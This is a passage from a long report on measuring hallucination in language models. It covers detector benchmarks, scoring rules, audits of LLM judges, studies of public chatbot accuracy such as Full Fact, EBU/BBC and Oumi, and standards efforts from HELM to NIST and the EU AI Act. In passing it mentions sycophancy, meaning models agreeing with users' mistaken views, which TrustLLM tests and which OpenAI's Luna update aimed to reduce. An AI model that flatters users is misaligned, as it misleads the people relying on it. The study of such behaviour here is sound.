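Semantic entropy does much worse here than in Farquhar and colleagues' study, where it averaged 0.79. Li and colleagues sampled five answers per question instead of ten, which may be part of the reason. In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy scored between 0.70 and 0.83 on three sets of questions with ten samples.

The two large comparisons disagree on RAGTruth, where SAPLMA scored 0.46 in PARALLAX and at least 0.70 in OpenHalDet. One likely reason is that each model in OpenHalDet wrote its own answers, while PARALLAX used RAGTruth's human-labeled answers, which six earlier models had written. The PARALLAX probe also had only about 400 training examples. Singh and colleagues trained on 10,563 RAGTruth examples and reached an AUROC above 0.81 with small models that were also reading other models' answers. RAGTruth is hard, but the PARALLAX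 result doesn't show that activations contain no useful signal there.

### Which errors and which words count

Two tests can require a detector to make different judgments about the same answers. HaluEval covers only whether an answer is hallucinated. RAGTruth separates conflicts with the source from baseless additions, and obvious cases from subtle ones. In FaithBench, a collection of machine-generated summaries, annotators could also label a hallucination as benign. A detector that flags a harmless addition is correct under HaluEval's rule, but may be useless to an editor who only cares about harmful additions.

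Tests also differ in whether the detector must judge a whole response, a single claim or a span (the exact words that are wrong). Spans are especially difficult because annotators mark the same error differently. If the year is wrong in "Ilse Marton was born in Szeged in 1911", one annotator may mark "1911" and another "in 1911".

Belikova and Rykov show how much a detector's score depends on the scoring rule. They took 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM, a collection in which several people marked each text, and scored one annotator's marks as if they were a detector's output, against everything the other annotators had marked. The middle column applies the same scoring rules to a detector that marks "1911" where the reference is "in 1911". The last column covers 376 cases in which the one annotator's spans lay strictly inside the others' larger ones.

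| Measure | "1911" against "in 1911" | Average over the 376 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0.032 |
| DetEval (must cover 80% of the reference span) | 0 | 0.281 |
| Shared characters ÷ all marked characters | 0.57 | 0.503 |
| Character F1 | 0.73 | 0.605 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 1 | 1.000 |

Belikova and Rykov designed the last measure. It gives full credit if the predicted span lies entirely inside a reference span. If the detector marked "in 1911" and the reference was "1911", the score would be 0. A detector could also get a perfect score by marking a single character in each wrong passage, which would cover about 3% of the text marked in the reference. They therefore recommend reporting the measure together with a measure of overlap.

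In their experiment, the average annotator had a character F1 of only 0.65 when compared with the text that most of the other annotators had marked. A detector with that score on this collection would match the consensus about as well as the average annotator does.

### How well LLM judges agree with people

LLM judges grade answers in most of the tests described so far, and in OpenHalDet they also supply the labels for testing detectors. Any systematic error in a judge therefore becomes part of the standard used to score the models and detectors.

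*The Illusion of Progress* gives one of the more useful checks. On the 200 answers that people had judged, GPT-4o mini also caught 67 of the 70 wrong ones, but it wrongly rejected only 24 of the 130 correct ones, compared with 100 for ROUGE. It therefore agreed with people on 173 of 200 answers, or 86.5%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. People called 35% of the answers wrong and the judge called 45.5% wrong, so two independent raters with those habits would agree 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

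kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The judge's kappa with the human annotators was (0.865 − 0.514) ÷ (1 − 0.514), or 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. ROUGE's kappa was 0.14. The annotators' kappa with one another was 0.80, so the judge agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. The sample contained many disputed answers, so the judge would probably do better on a random sample.

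The judge, however, rejected far more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones, so it would have put the share of wrong answers at 45.5% instead of 35%. Other judges err the other way or favour models from their own family. These biases are worse than random noise because adding more questions does not average them out. Chen and colleagues found that mistakes in training labels harmed detectors significantly when the mistakes depended on the content of the answer, but not when they were random.

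Judges are also detectors. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, asking a language model whether the source supports an answer was competitive with specialised methods. Tamber and colleagues show their judge annotated examples from other models' responses to the same article. These examples are relevant, but someone has to annotate responses to every article first.

### Auditing a judge on a sample

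A tester who relies on a judge can check it with a few hundred human labels. Suppose a judge has read 1,000 claims and marked 100 as false. A purely random sample would contain few marked claims, so it is better to sample the two groups separately:

1. Take all 100 marked claims and a random 200 of the 900 unmarked ones, and shuffle them.
2. Have two people label each claim without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model.
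3. Compute the agreement between the two people, then let them settle their differences.
4. Compare the settled labels with the judge's verdicts.

Suppose a judge marks 100 of 1,000 claims as false. A check of all 100 finds that 70 are really false, and a check of 200 random unmarked claims finds 4 false ones, which suggests about 18 among all 900 unmarked claims. The judge's precision is then 70%, its recall is about 80% (70 of 88), and the corrected share of false claims is 8.8% instead of 10%.

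The recall estimate is much less certain than it looks because it depends on only 4 claims. The 95% confidence interval for the number of false claims among the 900 is about 5 to 45, which puts recall between 61% and 93%. A tester who needs to know how many errors the judge misses should label mostly claims that the judge passed.

When the results will be used to rank models, the judge needs a separate audit on each model's answers, because a model's style can affect the rate of false alarms, as with Vectara's classifier. The tester can check for this by confirming that the verdict stays the same when the judge is given short and padded versions of the same answer, or the same facts in two models' styles.

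### Rare errors and false alarms

Even when a detector's error rates have been measured accurately, most of the claims it flags can be true if false claims are rare. If 5% of 1,000 claims are false, a detector that catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones will flag 40 false claims and 95 true ones.

| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
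| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged claims are false, a precision of 30%. The true claims outnumber the false ones by 19 to 1, so a small share of them produces more flags than a large share of the false ones. The same detector gives these results for different shares of false claims:

| Share of claims that are false | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
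|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The first row resembles HaluEval and HaluBench, where half the answers are false. The last row is closer to the error rate of the best current models, if OpenAI's figure of 0.8% incorrect claims for GPT-5.2 Thinking is right. To reach 90% precision when 5% of claims are false, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 95 to 4, or less than 0.5% of the true claims.

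Whether 30% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged claim. A program that deleted all 135 would remove more than two true claims for every false one. An editor who checked them by hand would find an error in about one in three, compared with one in twenty without the detector. The editor would still miss the ten errors the detector did not flag, which are about 1.2% of the unflagged claims. Before buying a detector, a company should label a sample of its own output to estimate how common errors are, then calculate the detector's precision at that rate.

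### When automatic detection is impossible

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* whether a perfect detector could exist in principle. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. One of these is the real world, but the detector is not told which. They represent the language model as the set of statements it can produce, and say it hallucinates if any of them is false in the real world.

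The detector receives true statements one at a time. An adversary chooses their order and may repeat them, but must eventually show every true statement. After each one, the detector may check whether particular statements hold in particular worlds and whether the model can produce them. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on, even if it never detects that it has reached that point.

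The theorem is that such a detector exists exactly when a program could identify the real world from the same true statements. A program that has identified the real world can check the model's statements against it. Conversely, a program that has a detector can identify the real world by running the detector on each possible world as if that world were a model. The program discards worlds that lack a true statement it has seen, and the detector rules out those that contain false statements. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that identification from true examples alone is possible only for very limited collections of worlds, so the same is true of detection.

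A small example with statements numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on shows the difficulty. In one world, all of them are true. In the others, only the first is true, or only the first two, and so on. The model produces every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the one where all are true.

The adversary repeats statement 1. If that were the only true statement, the model would be hallucinating, so the detector must eventually flag it. The adversary then repeats statement 2 until the detector flags the model again, then statement 3, and so on forever. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinated, but the detector has flagged it infinitely many times.

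(Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which each world contains the multiples of one number. Detection is possible there, contrary to what they write, because the smallest number shown eventually identifies the world. The theorem does not depend on this example.)

Labelled errors make detection possible for every countable list of worlds. In the second version of the game, the adversary must show every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector checks whether the model can produce any statement labelled false so far. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements eventually appears, and the detector is right from then on. If the model doesn't hallucinate, the detector never raises an alarm.

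Both results describe what happens in the limit, with unlimited computing power and examples. They assume error-free data, a sharp line between true and false, and a model that takes no prompts. They concern whether a model ever hallucinates, not whether a given answer is false. A detector like SelfCheckGPT can therefore beat chance without labelled errors, and a fact-checker who finds a source that contradicts a claim has information that is unavailable in the first game.

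Karbasi and colleagues see their work as support for training with human feedback. It supports using labelled errors in principle, but it doesn't establish how many a developer would need to collect. They also leave open whether labels containing mistakes would be enough and whether it is easier to detect that a model's share of false statements exceeds some threshold.

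## Measuring chatbots in public use

Most benchmarks test a language model with fixed questions under conditions the tester controls. A chatbot in public use is a product built around a model, with a search engine, standing instructions and settings that its company can change at any time. To find out how often people receive false answers, researchers have to test the product itself, as NewsGuard does using known false claims.

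### Why a benchmark score differs from the error rate users meet

Benchmark questions can be harder or easier than the ones people ask. SimpleQA selected questions that models got wrong, which raises the error rate. But it left out questions whose answers change, such as those about this week's news or the current rate of a benefit, which many people ask chatbots.

Live search can also raise or lower the error rate. It nearly eliminated errors on SimpleQA Verified, where some web page usually has the answer. However, a search can return an old or unreliable page, and the chatbot may repeat its claims.

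Companies often replace the model behind a chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced a new default model for ChatGPT on 6 August. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*, free users moved to GPT-6 Luna in October and paying users moved to the larger GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI updated Luna on 29 October. Free users therefore had at least four versions of ChatGPT between July and the end of October. A company can also change a chatbot's search engine or instructions without telling anyone.

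The same version of a chatbot can answer a question differently from one day to the next, because the model samples its words at random and search results change. Researchers can't measure this variation with a benchmark if they ask each question only once.

### Choosing questions, repeats and raters

A random sample of real conversations would be ideal, but only the companies hold those conversations. Other researchers collect questions from an audience, write questions they consider typical, or generate them with a program. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), for example, has 22,000 pairs of questions and answers generated from the UK government's website. It covers far more rules than a person could cover by hand, but its questions may differ from those that citizens ask. It also tests models rather than the chatbots built on them.

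Asking a chatbot the same questions repeatedly measures its consistency but adds little to the estimate of its overall error rate. Suppose a chatbot always answers 20 of 22 questions correctly and always gets the other two wrong. Asking all 22 every day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers, of which 9.1% are wrong. If the tester treats these answers as independent, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points. But the tester has tried only 22 questions, and a different 22 could easily give a different result. The standard error for a random sample of 22 questions is 6.1 points.

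Raters need a reference answer that was correct on the date of each response, since some answers, such as the name of the prime minister, can change within months. They also need a severity scale, so that a misspelt name counts less than a wrong appeal deadline.

### Full Fact's daily questions

In October 2026, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact published the first report of a planned year-long series, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers by hand. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and says the test began in mid-July. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact used five criteria:

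- **Factuality:** the claims are accurate and match the evidence.
- **Transparency:** the chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** the information is current, or the chatbot recognises that it may not be.
- **Consistency:** the answer stays materially the same over time and when the question is worded differently.
- **Civic responsibility:** answers on democratic questions are balanced and do not amplify misinformation.

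The chatbots Full Fact tested answered many of its questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. These results are compatible with NewsGuard's less favourable ones because NewsGuard builds its prompts around false claims, while Full Fact asked questions such as whether a voter needs ID.

The chatbots repeatedly gave outdated answers. When asked how much money asylum seekers receive, several cited a weekly rate of £8.86, although it had been replaced by £9.95 in June 2025. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the old figure as the answer. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

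Answers also changed from day to day. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots said 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won its latest European title. According to Full Fact, one chatbot gave no coherent answer in one case.

Some errors came from the chatbots' own calculations. On 4 August, Gemini gave the number of migrants who had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026 as 12,210. TRT Haber reports that the fact-checkers worked out that Gemini had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total of 14,526 up to 1 August. The subtraction was right, so a rater who checked only the arithmetic would have missed that the result still included the arrivals on 1 August.

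Several chatbots also presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. Such an answer may be right for a user in England but wrong for one in Scotland, so a question's error rate can depend on where the user lives.

The examples are good evidence that these problems occur in more than one chatbot, but 22 questions are too few to estimate how common they are. Each question makes up 4.5% of the set, so a chatbot's score could change considerably if Full Fact replaced two or three questions. The correct answers to several questions had recently changed, so outdated responses may be more common in this test than in ordinary use.

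### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger study with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, they asked the chatbots 30 core questions that had come from audiences. Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact.

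For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues, or said they didn't know. A toolkit published with the study defines a significant issue as one that the EBU and BBC think could materially mislead the user.

| | At least one significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
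| All four | 45% | 31% |

In the study, 81% of responses had at least a minor problem, 45% had a significant problem, and 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. Citing 45% as the share of false answers therefore more than doubles the study's figure for accuracy. All four chatbots had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of responses, so Gemini's poor overall result came mostly from missing or wrong sources.

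Outdated information was common here too. In late May 2025, Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and, in the same response, that he had died on 21 April. Of the 1,053 responses with a direct quote, 12% had a significant problem with the quote, such as words that did not appear in the source.

The rates varied widely between questions. 47% of responses about the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different mix of questions would have given a different average.

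The broadcasters began each prompt by asking the chatbot to use their own material where possible, which few users would do, so the sourcing figures are a limited guide to ordinary use. Each broadcaster rated its own set of responses, which makes differences in strictness hard to separate from differences between languages. The German broadcaster DW found significant issues in 53% of the responses it rated and accuracy problems in 29%, both well above the average. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because chatbots may draw readers away from their sites.

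The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so it could compare 362 earlier responses with 237 new ones. The share of responses with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%. The first drop is probably too large to be chance, but the accuracy drop could be chance because it is only about 1.6 times its standard error, even before allowing for repeated questions. The products also differed between rounds, because the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity.

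DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but they do not appear to have published another round. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports a newer study, from May 2026, by Forum AI, a startup that asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error. Forum AI used different questions, counted any factual error and graded the answers with its own AI model, so this result isn't evidence that chatbots got worse after 2025.

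Accuracy can also depend on the language of the question. Stanford HAI, an AI institute, tested six chatbots on news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. The chatbots did worse on questions in Hindi, and nine of the ten sites they cited most were primarily in English. An error rate measured in English may therefore underestimate the error rate for questions in Hindi.

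### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above its search results. The AI company Oumi tested them with the questions from SimpleQA at the request of The New York Times. According to the newspaper's story, reprinted by the Miami Herald, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in each of two rounds. The first was in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and the second was in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

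A program entered each question into Google, saved a screenshot of the overview and turned it into text. It then extracted the linked passages from the cited pages. One LLM judge compared the overview with SimpleQA's reference answer. Another, Oumi's own HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim.

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers without full support | 37% | 56% |
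| Correct and fully supported, among all overviews | about 54% | 39% |

In the last row, the first figure is calculated from the two figures above it, and the second figure was published by Oumi. With Gemini 3, the cited passages supported 67% of individual claims. An overview fails if any claim lacks support, so longer overviews fail more often.

The share of correct answers that readers could not verify through the linked sources may be lower than the 56% that The Decoder reports, based on Oumi's test. Oumi's judge saw the passages that the links pointed to, along with each page's title and address, while a reader who opens the page can read the rest of it. Oumi acknowledges that Google may use other text from these pages, or sources it does not show.

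The 9% error rate has other uncertainties. Oumi analysed only overviews in which every link led to a specific passage it could find, and these may differ from the rest. It checked HallOumi's verdicts by hand on just 25 accurate overviews. It names the model that judged correctness as GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another. If 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, as its creators estimated, up to a third of the apparent errors could be correct answers.

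Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for, and said it preferred SimpleQA Verified. Oumi replied that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other. This answers much of the objection about errors, but not the one about what people search for, because SimpleQA Verified is drawn from the same obscure questions.

That objection matters most when someone applies the rate to all of Google's traffic. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) assumes 5 trillion searches a year, an overview on half of them and an error rate of 9%. This gives 225 billion wrong answers a year, or about 616 million a day. If the error rate on ordinary searches were 1%, the daily figure would be 68 million, and we can't tell from Oumi's data which figure is closer to the truth.

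### OpenAI's measurements of factual errors

Model builders can test their models on the questions that users really ask. In the August system card, OpenAI used three sets of prompts:

- prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts
- conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error
- difficult medical, legal and financial prompts

OpenAI uses a language model with web access to look for errors, and reports error rates for both claims and whole responses. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets of prompts. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial prompts and by about 30% on the others.

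A 60% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%, and the difference between these matters greatly to users. OpenAI warns that even the rates themselves do not reflect how common errors are in ChatGPT, because it chose prompts likely to produce errors. The conversations flagged by users are also biased towards errors that people notice, so an outdated benefit rate that looks plausible may never enter the set. OpenAI used flagged conversations again for its next models, and Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor.

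A newer version can be less accurate than the one before it. According to Aigazine, GPT-5.1 Thinking had errors in 1.5% of its claims and major errors in 8.8% of its responses, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for the older GPT-5 Thinking. The prompts were designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

A similar setback occurred in October 2026. The Argentine news site Infobae (2026) reports that OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna on 29 October to give shorter, less flattering answers. In an addendum to the model's system card, OpenAI disclosed that the new version had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six measures, but lower rates than GPT-5.6 Luna. The six measures are probably the claim and response rates for the three sets of prompts. The update reached free and logged-out ChatGPT users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan. Plus and Pro subscribers get this version only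 after they use up their GPT-6 messages.

Shorter answers contain fewer claims, so a smaller share of them should contain an error. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. Then 18.2% of answers contain an error. If answers become 12% shorter, as the addendum reports, and lose claims in proportion, that share falls to 16.2%. It stays at 18.2% only if the error rate per claim rises to 1.14%. Shorter answers therefore can't by themselves explain the rise in the share of answers with an error, and the remaining claims must have become less reliable. Length-adjusted scores on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health questions, also fell, from 50.4 to 48.2.

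Outsiders can check little of this. OpenAI describes its prompt sets but does not list the prompts, so nobody else can repeat the measurement. Infobae notes that the addendum shows the error rates only in a chart. Mistakes in published results may also go unnoticed until the company finds them. In September, for example, OpenAI revised the HealthBench scores of GPT-6 Astra because it had configured the test wrongly.

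Outsiders can still ask a chatbot their own questions and record the answers, but they may be unable to test an old version once the company has replaced it. A daily record such as Full Fact's would let them compare answers from before and after 29 October, if it contained enough questions to detect a small change.

### Which error rate applies to which users

The studies count different things as errors, and each describes a different group of users.

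| Source | What counts as an error | Result | Users it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact | Failures on five criteria | Examples, but no general rate | People in the UK who ask about the topics of the 22 questions |
| EBU and BBC | A significant accuracy issue | 20% of responses | People who asked free chatbots similar news questions in mid-2025 |
| The Straits Times, on Forum AI | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% of election answers | People who ask about elections, if Forum AI's questions are typical |
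| Oumi | A wrong answer to the question | 9% of overviews | People who search Google for obscure facts |
| Aigazine, on OpenAI's test | At least one major error | 5.8% of responses | Users of GPT-5.2 Thinking, if the prompts resemble their own |
| OpenAI | A factual error on difficult prompts | About 60% lower rates than the previous model | No typical group; the result compares two models |

The 5.8% figure comes closest to an average for everyday use, but it covers one model that OpenAI has since replaced, and OpenAI chose the prompts and ran the grader. To estimate the rate for all users of a chatbot, a company would have to sample conversations at random and have independent people check them.

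Even that average would fit few individual users. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 20% of questions about the news, 9% of questions about obscure facts and 2% of everything else. Someone who asks 10 questions about the news, 10 about obscure facts and 80 others gets a wrong answer 4.5% of the time. For someone who asks 60 about the news, 10 about obscure facts and 30 others, the rate is 13.5%.

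## Standardising trustworthiness benchmarks

Without an agreed way to measure false output, a buyer can pick the worse of two products. Suppose a hospital asks two developers how often their summarising tools hallucinate. The first answers 4%, meaning the share of claims that are false, and the second answers 12%, meaning the share of summaries with at least one false claim. If the second developer's summaries contain ten claims each and errors are independent, only about 1.3% of its claims are false, so its tool is more accurate.

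A standard could prevent this by fixing some or all of the following:

- definitions, such as what counts as a claim and whether an unsupported claim is an error
- the questions, documents and reference answers
- prompts and settings, such as web search and reasoning effort
- scoring, including the denominator, the treatment of abstentions and the choice of judge
- how testers report uncertainty
- who runs the test

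A standard that fixes all six is a single shared test, but one that fixes only definitions and reporting lets testers choose questions that suit their product.

### HELM, DecodingTrust and TrustLLM

Academic researchers tried shared tests first. Before Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) in 2022, companies mostly chose their own tests, and the average model had results for only 17.9% of HELM's core tests. The Stanford team raised this figure to 96% by testing 30 models under the same conditions.

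A model's score can depend heavily on the format of the prompt. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, Meta's OPT-175B scored 79.1% when each answer option came in a separate prompt, but only 30.2% when a single prompt listed them all.

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) later evaluated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and *TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 16 models on more than 30 datasets. The three suites differ greatly in how much they cover truthfulness.

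| Suite | Truthfulness | Safety | Fairness | Robustness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | One question set, TruthfulQA | Toxicity score | Own score | Own score | No score |
| DecodingTrust | Small part of robustness | Toxicity | Fairness and stereotypes | Three areas | Own area |
| TrustLLM | Own area | Own area | Own area | Own area | Own area |

The part of DecodingTrust closest to a hallucination test is a set of questions about events after the models' training data ended, with "I don't know" among the options. A model could do well on the suite overall and still make many factual errors.

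TrustLLM divides truthfulness into misinformation, hallucination, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's mistaken opinions) and the ability to correct a false statement in the prompt. Its hallucination tests include TruthfulQA and HaluEval. In both, a program can partly tell true answers from false ones by their wording, and TrustLLM inherits this flaw.

HELM later became a family of separate leaderboards. HELM Lite, a smaller version from 2023, dropped TruthfulQA, and HELM Safety (2024) deals mainly with harmful requests and bias. DecodingTrust became the basis of a public safety leaderboard in 2024. Members of the TrustLLM team later built TrustGen (2025), which generates new test items so that models cannot memorise them.

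### MLCommons and AILuminate

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, is best known for MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware. MLPerf requires a minimum output quality, so a system cannot win on speed by producing poor output, but it does not measure how often the model makes false statements.

MLCommons released its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. It grades chatbots on a five-step scale from poor to excellent, using about 24,000 prompts, half of them secret, to test for 12 kinds of harmful response, such as help with violent crime. None of the 12 covers general factual error. The closest are defamation, which involves false statements about real people, and specialised advice, which covers medical, legal or financial advice given without suitable caution. A chatbot could therefore get a high grade and still answer most SimpleQA questions incorrectly.

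### Hallucination in the Artificial Analysis index

A composite index combines several tests into one number, so its designers have to decide how much hallucination counts. The Intelligence Index v5.0 from Artificial Analysis averages nine tests with fixed weights. Accuracy on the company's AA-Omniscience test counts for 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, each of the two measures counted for 6.25% in v4.

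The change in weights can reverse a ranking. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. The same answers would earn these points:

| | v4 weights (out of 12.5) | v5.0 weights (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Haiku leads under the old weights and Gemini under the new ones. Raschka (2026), whose gallery of language models records the index, warns that differences between scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. On 2 November 2026, only 15 of the gallery's 110 entries had a v5.0 total.

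The formula also affects when a model should guess. Suppose a model gets 10% of all questions wrong. If it gets 20% right, attempting one more question raises its index score when its chance of being right is above 40%. That threshold rises to 56% if the model gets 50% right, and to 79% if it gets 70% right, because a more accurate model has fewer responses in the denominator of its hallucination rate, so each new error raises the rate more. A model that refused every question would still earn 5 of the 15 points.

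In any weighted average, high scores on other abilities can offset hallucinations. Based on the November 2026 figures for AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about two index points more than Claude Fable 5.1 from the two factual components. Claude Fable 5.1 would offset this with a 13-point lead on FrontierCode, a programming test with a weight of 15%.

Artificial Analysis uses a stricter rule in Harvey LAB-AA, a separate test of legal work, where any material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. This rule suits documents that a lawyer will file, but it makes the score depend heavily on what the judges consider material.

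### NIST's guidance and tests

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 600-1, a profile of 12 generative AI risks, including confabulation. NIST defines confabulation as confidently stated but false content, and also counts output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the model wrote earlier. NIST suggests, for example, that developers check the sources and citations in a model's output before release. The profile is voluntary and sets no acceptable error rate.

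In January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It describes three groups of practices: defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is mainly for technical staff who test AI systems, but NIST also expects it to help people who use the results to buy AI products. The guidance is voluntary and offers methods rather than a set of test questions. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes that evaluate AI, has issued a narrower best-practice document that does not cover how to build a test or interpret its results.

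A further report, AI 800-3, deals with uncertainty. It uses generalised linear mixed models, statistical models that can separate a language model's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, the idea is:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 0.5 has an 82% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of −1 and an 18% chance of correctly answering one with a difficulty of 2. By estimating how much difficulty varies, a tester can estimate accuracy on new questions of the same kind and its margin of error. NIST tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks and reports that it often gave more precise estimates than current techniques. None of the benchmarks is a hallucination test. The equation above has only two outcomes, right and wrong, so a tester would have to analyse abstentions separately.

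NIST has also begun to run tests itself. In its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which started in July 2026, volunteers submit models for testing on data they cannot see. NIST provides the data, metrics and scoring (NIST, 2026), so the programme covers most of what a standard could specify. However, its first three tasks test image analysis, so they do not measure factual errors in written answers.

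### ISO/IEC standards and the AI Act

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC had 48 AI standards in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The most relevant are ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating the accuracy of systems that process language, and ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. ISO and IEC have already published ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a certificate under it is not evidence of a low error rate.

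European standards can have legal effects. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum figure, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. High-risk uses include hiring and law enforcement, but giving false answers does not by itself make a general chatbot high-risk.

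The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy among ten areas in which the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards. Following such a standard is voluntary. But according to the Commission's request, once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

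The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 12 July 2026 as its adoption date and 14 October as the date it became applicable. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it to Article 17, which concerns a provider's internal procedures. The standard does not establish how to measure accuracy.

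The accuracy standard is at a much earlier stage. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as its starting date and shows no draft. Accuracy is now Part 4 of the framework, and DIN lists robustness as Part 5. DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", although its description is about transparency. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 4 will provide terminology, requirements and guidance for all sectors. A standard that general may leave a hospital to decide for itself whether an unsupported claim in a summary is an error.

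In 2024, the JRC, the European Commission's research service, expected that high-risk systems would have to comply with the AI Act from August 2026. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* later reported that several standards might not be ready until April 2027. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* postponed the requirements, partly because of these delays. Article 15 of the AI Act now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

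Even the new date is tight. CEN and CENELEC were about to put EN 18286 out for comment in late October 2025, and it became applicable almost a year later, even though they had already shortened the process. At that pace, a draft of the accuracy standard would have to go out for comment by about January 2027 to be ready that December. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, if the enquiry has a positive outcome, they skip the formal vote and deal with comments in the next version.

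### What each effort fixes

| Effort | What it fixes | Status in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HELM, DecodingTrust, TrustLLM | Questions, prompts and scoring | Academic tests, with later versions or successors |
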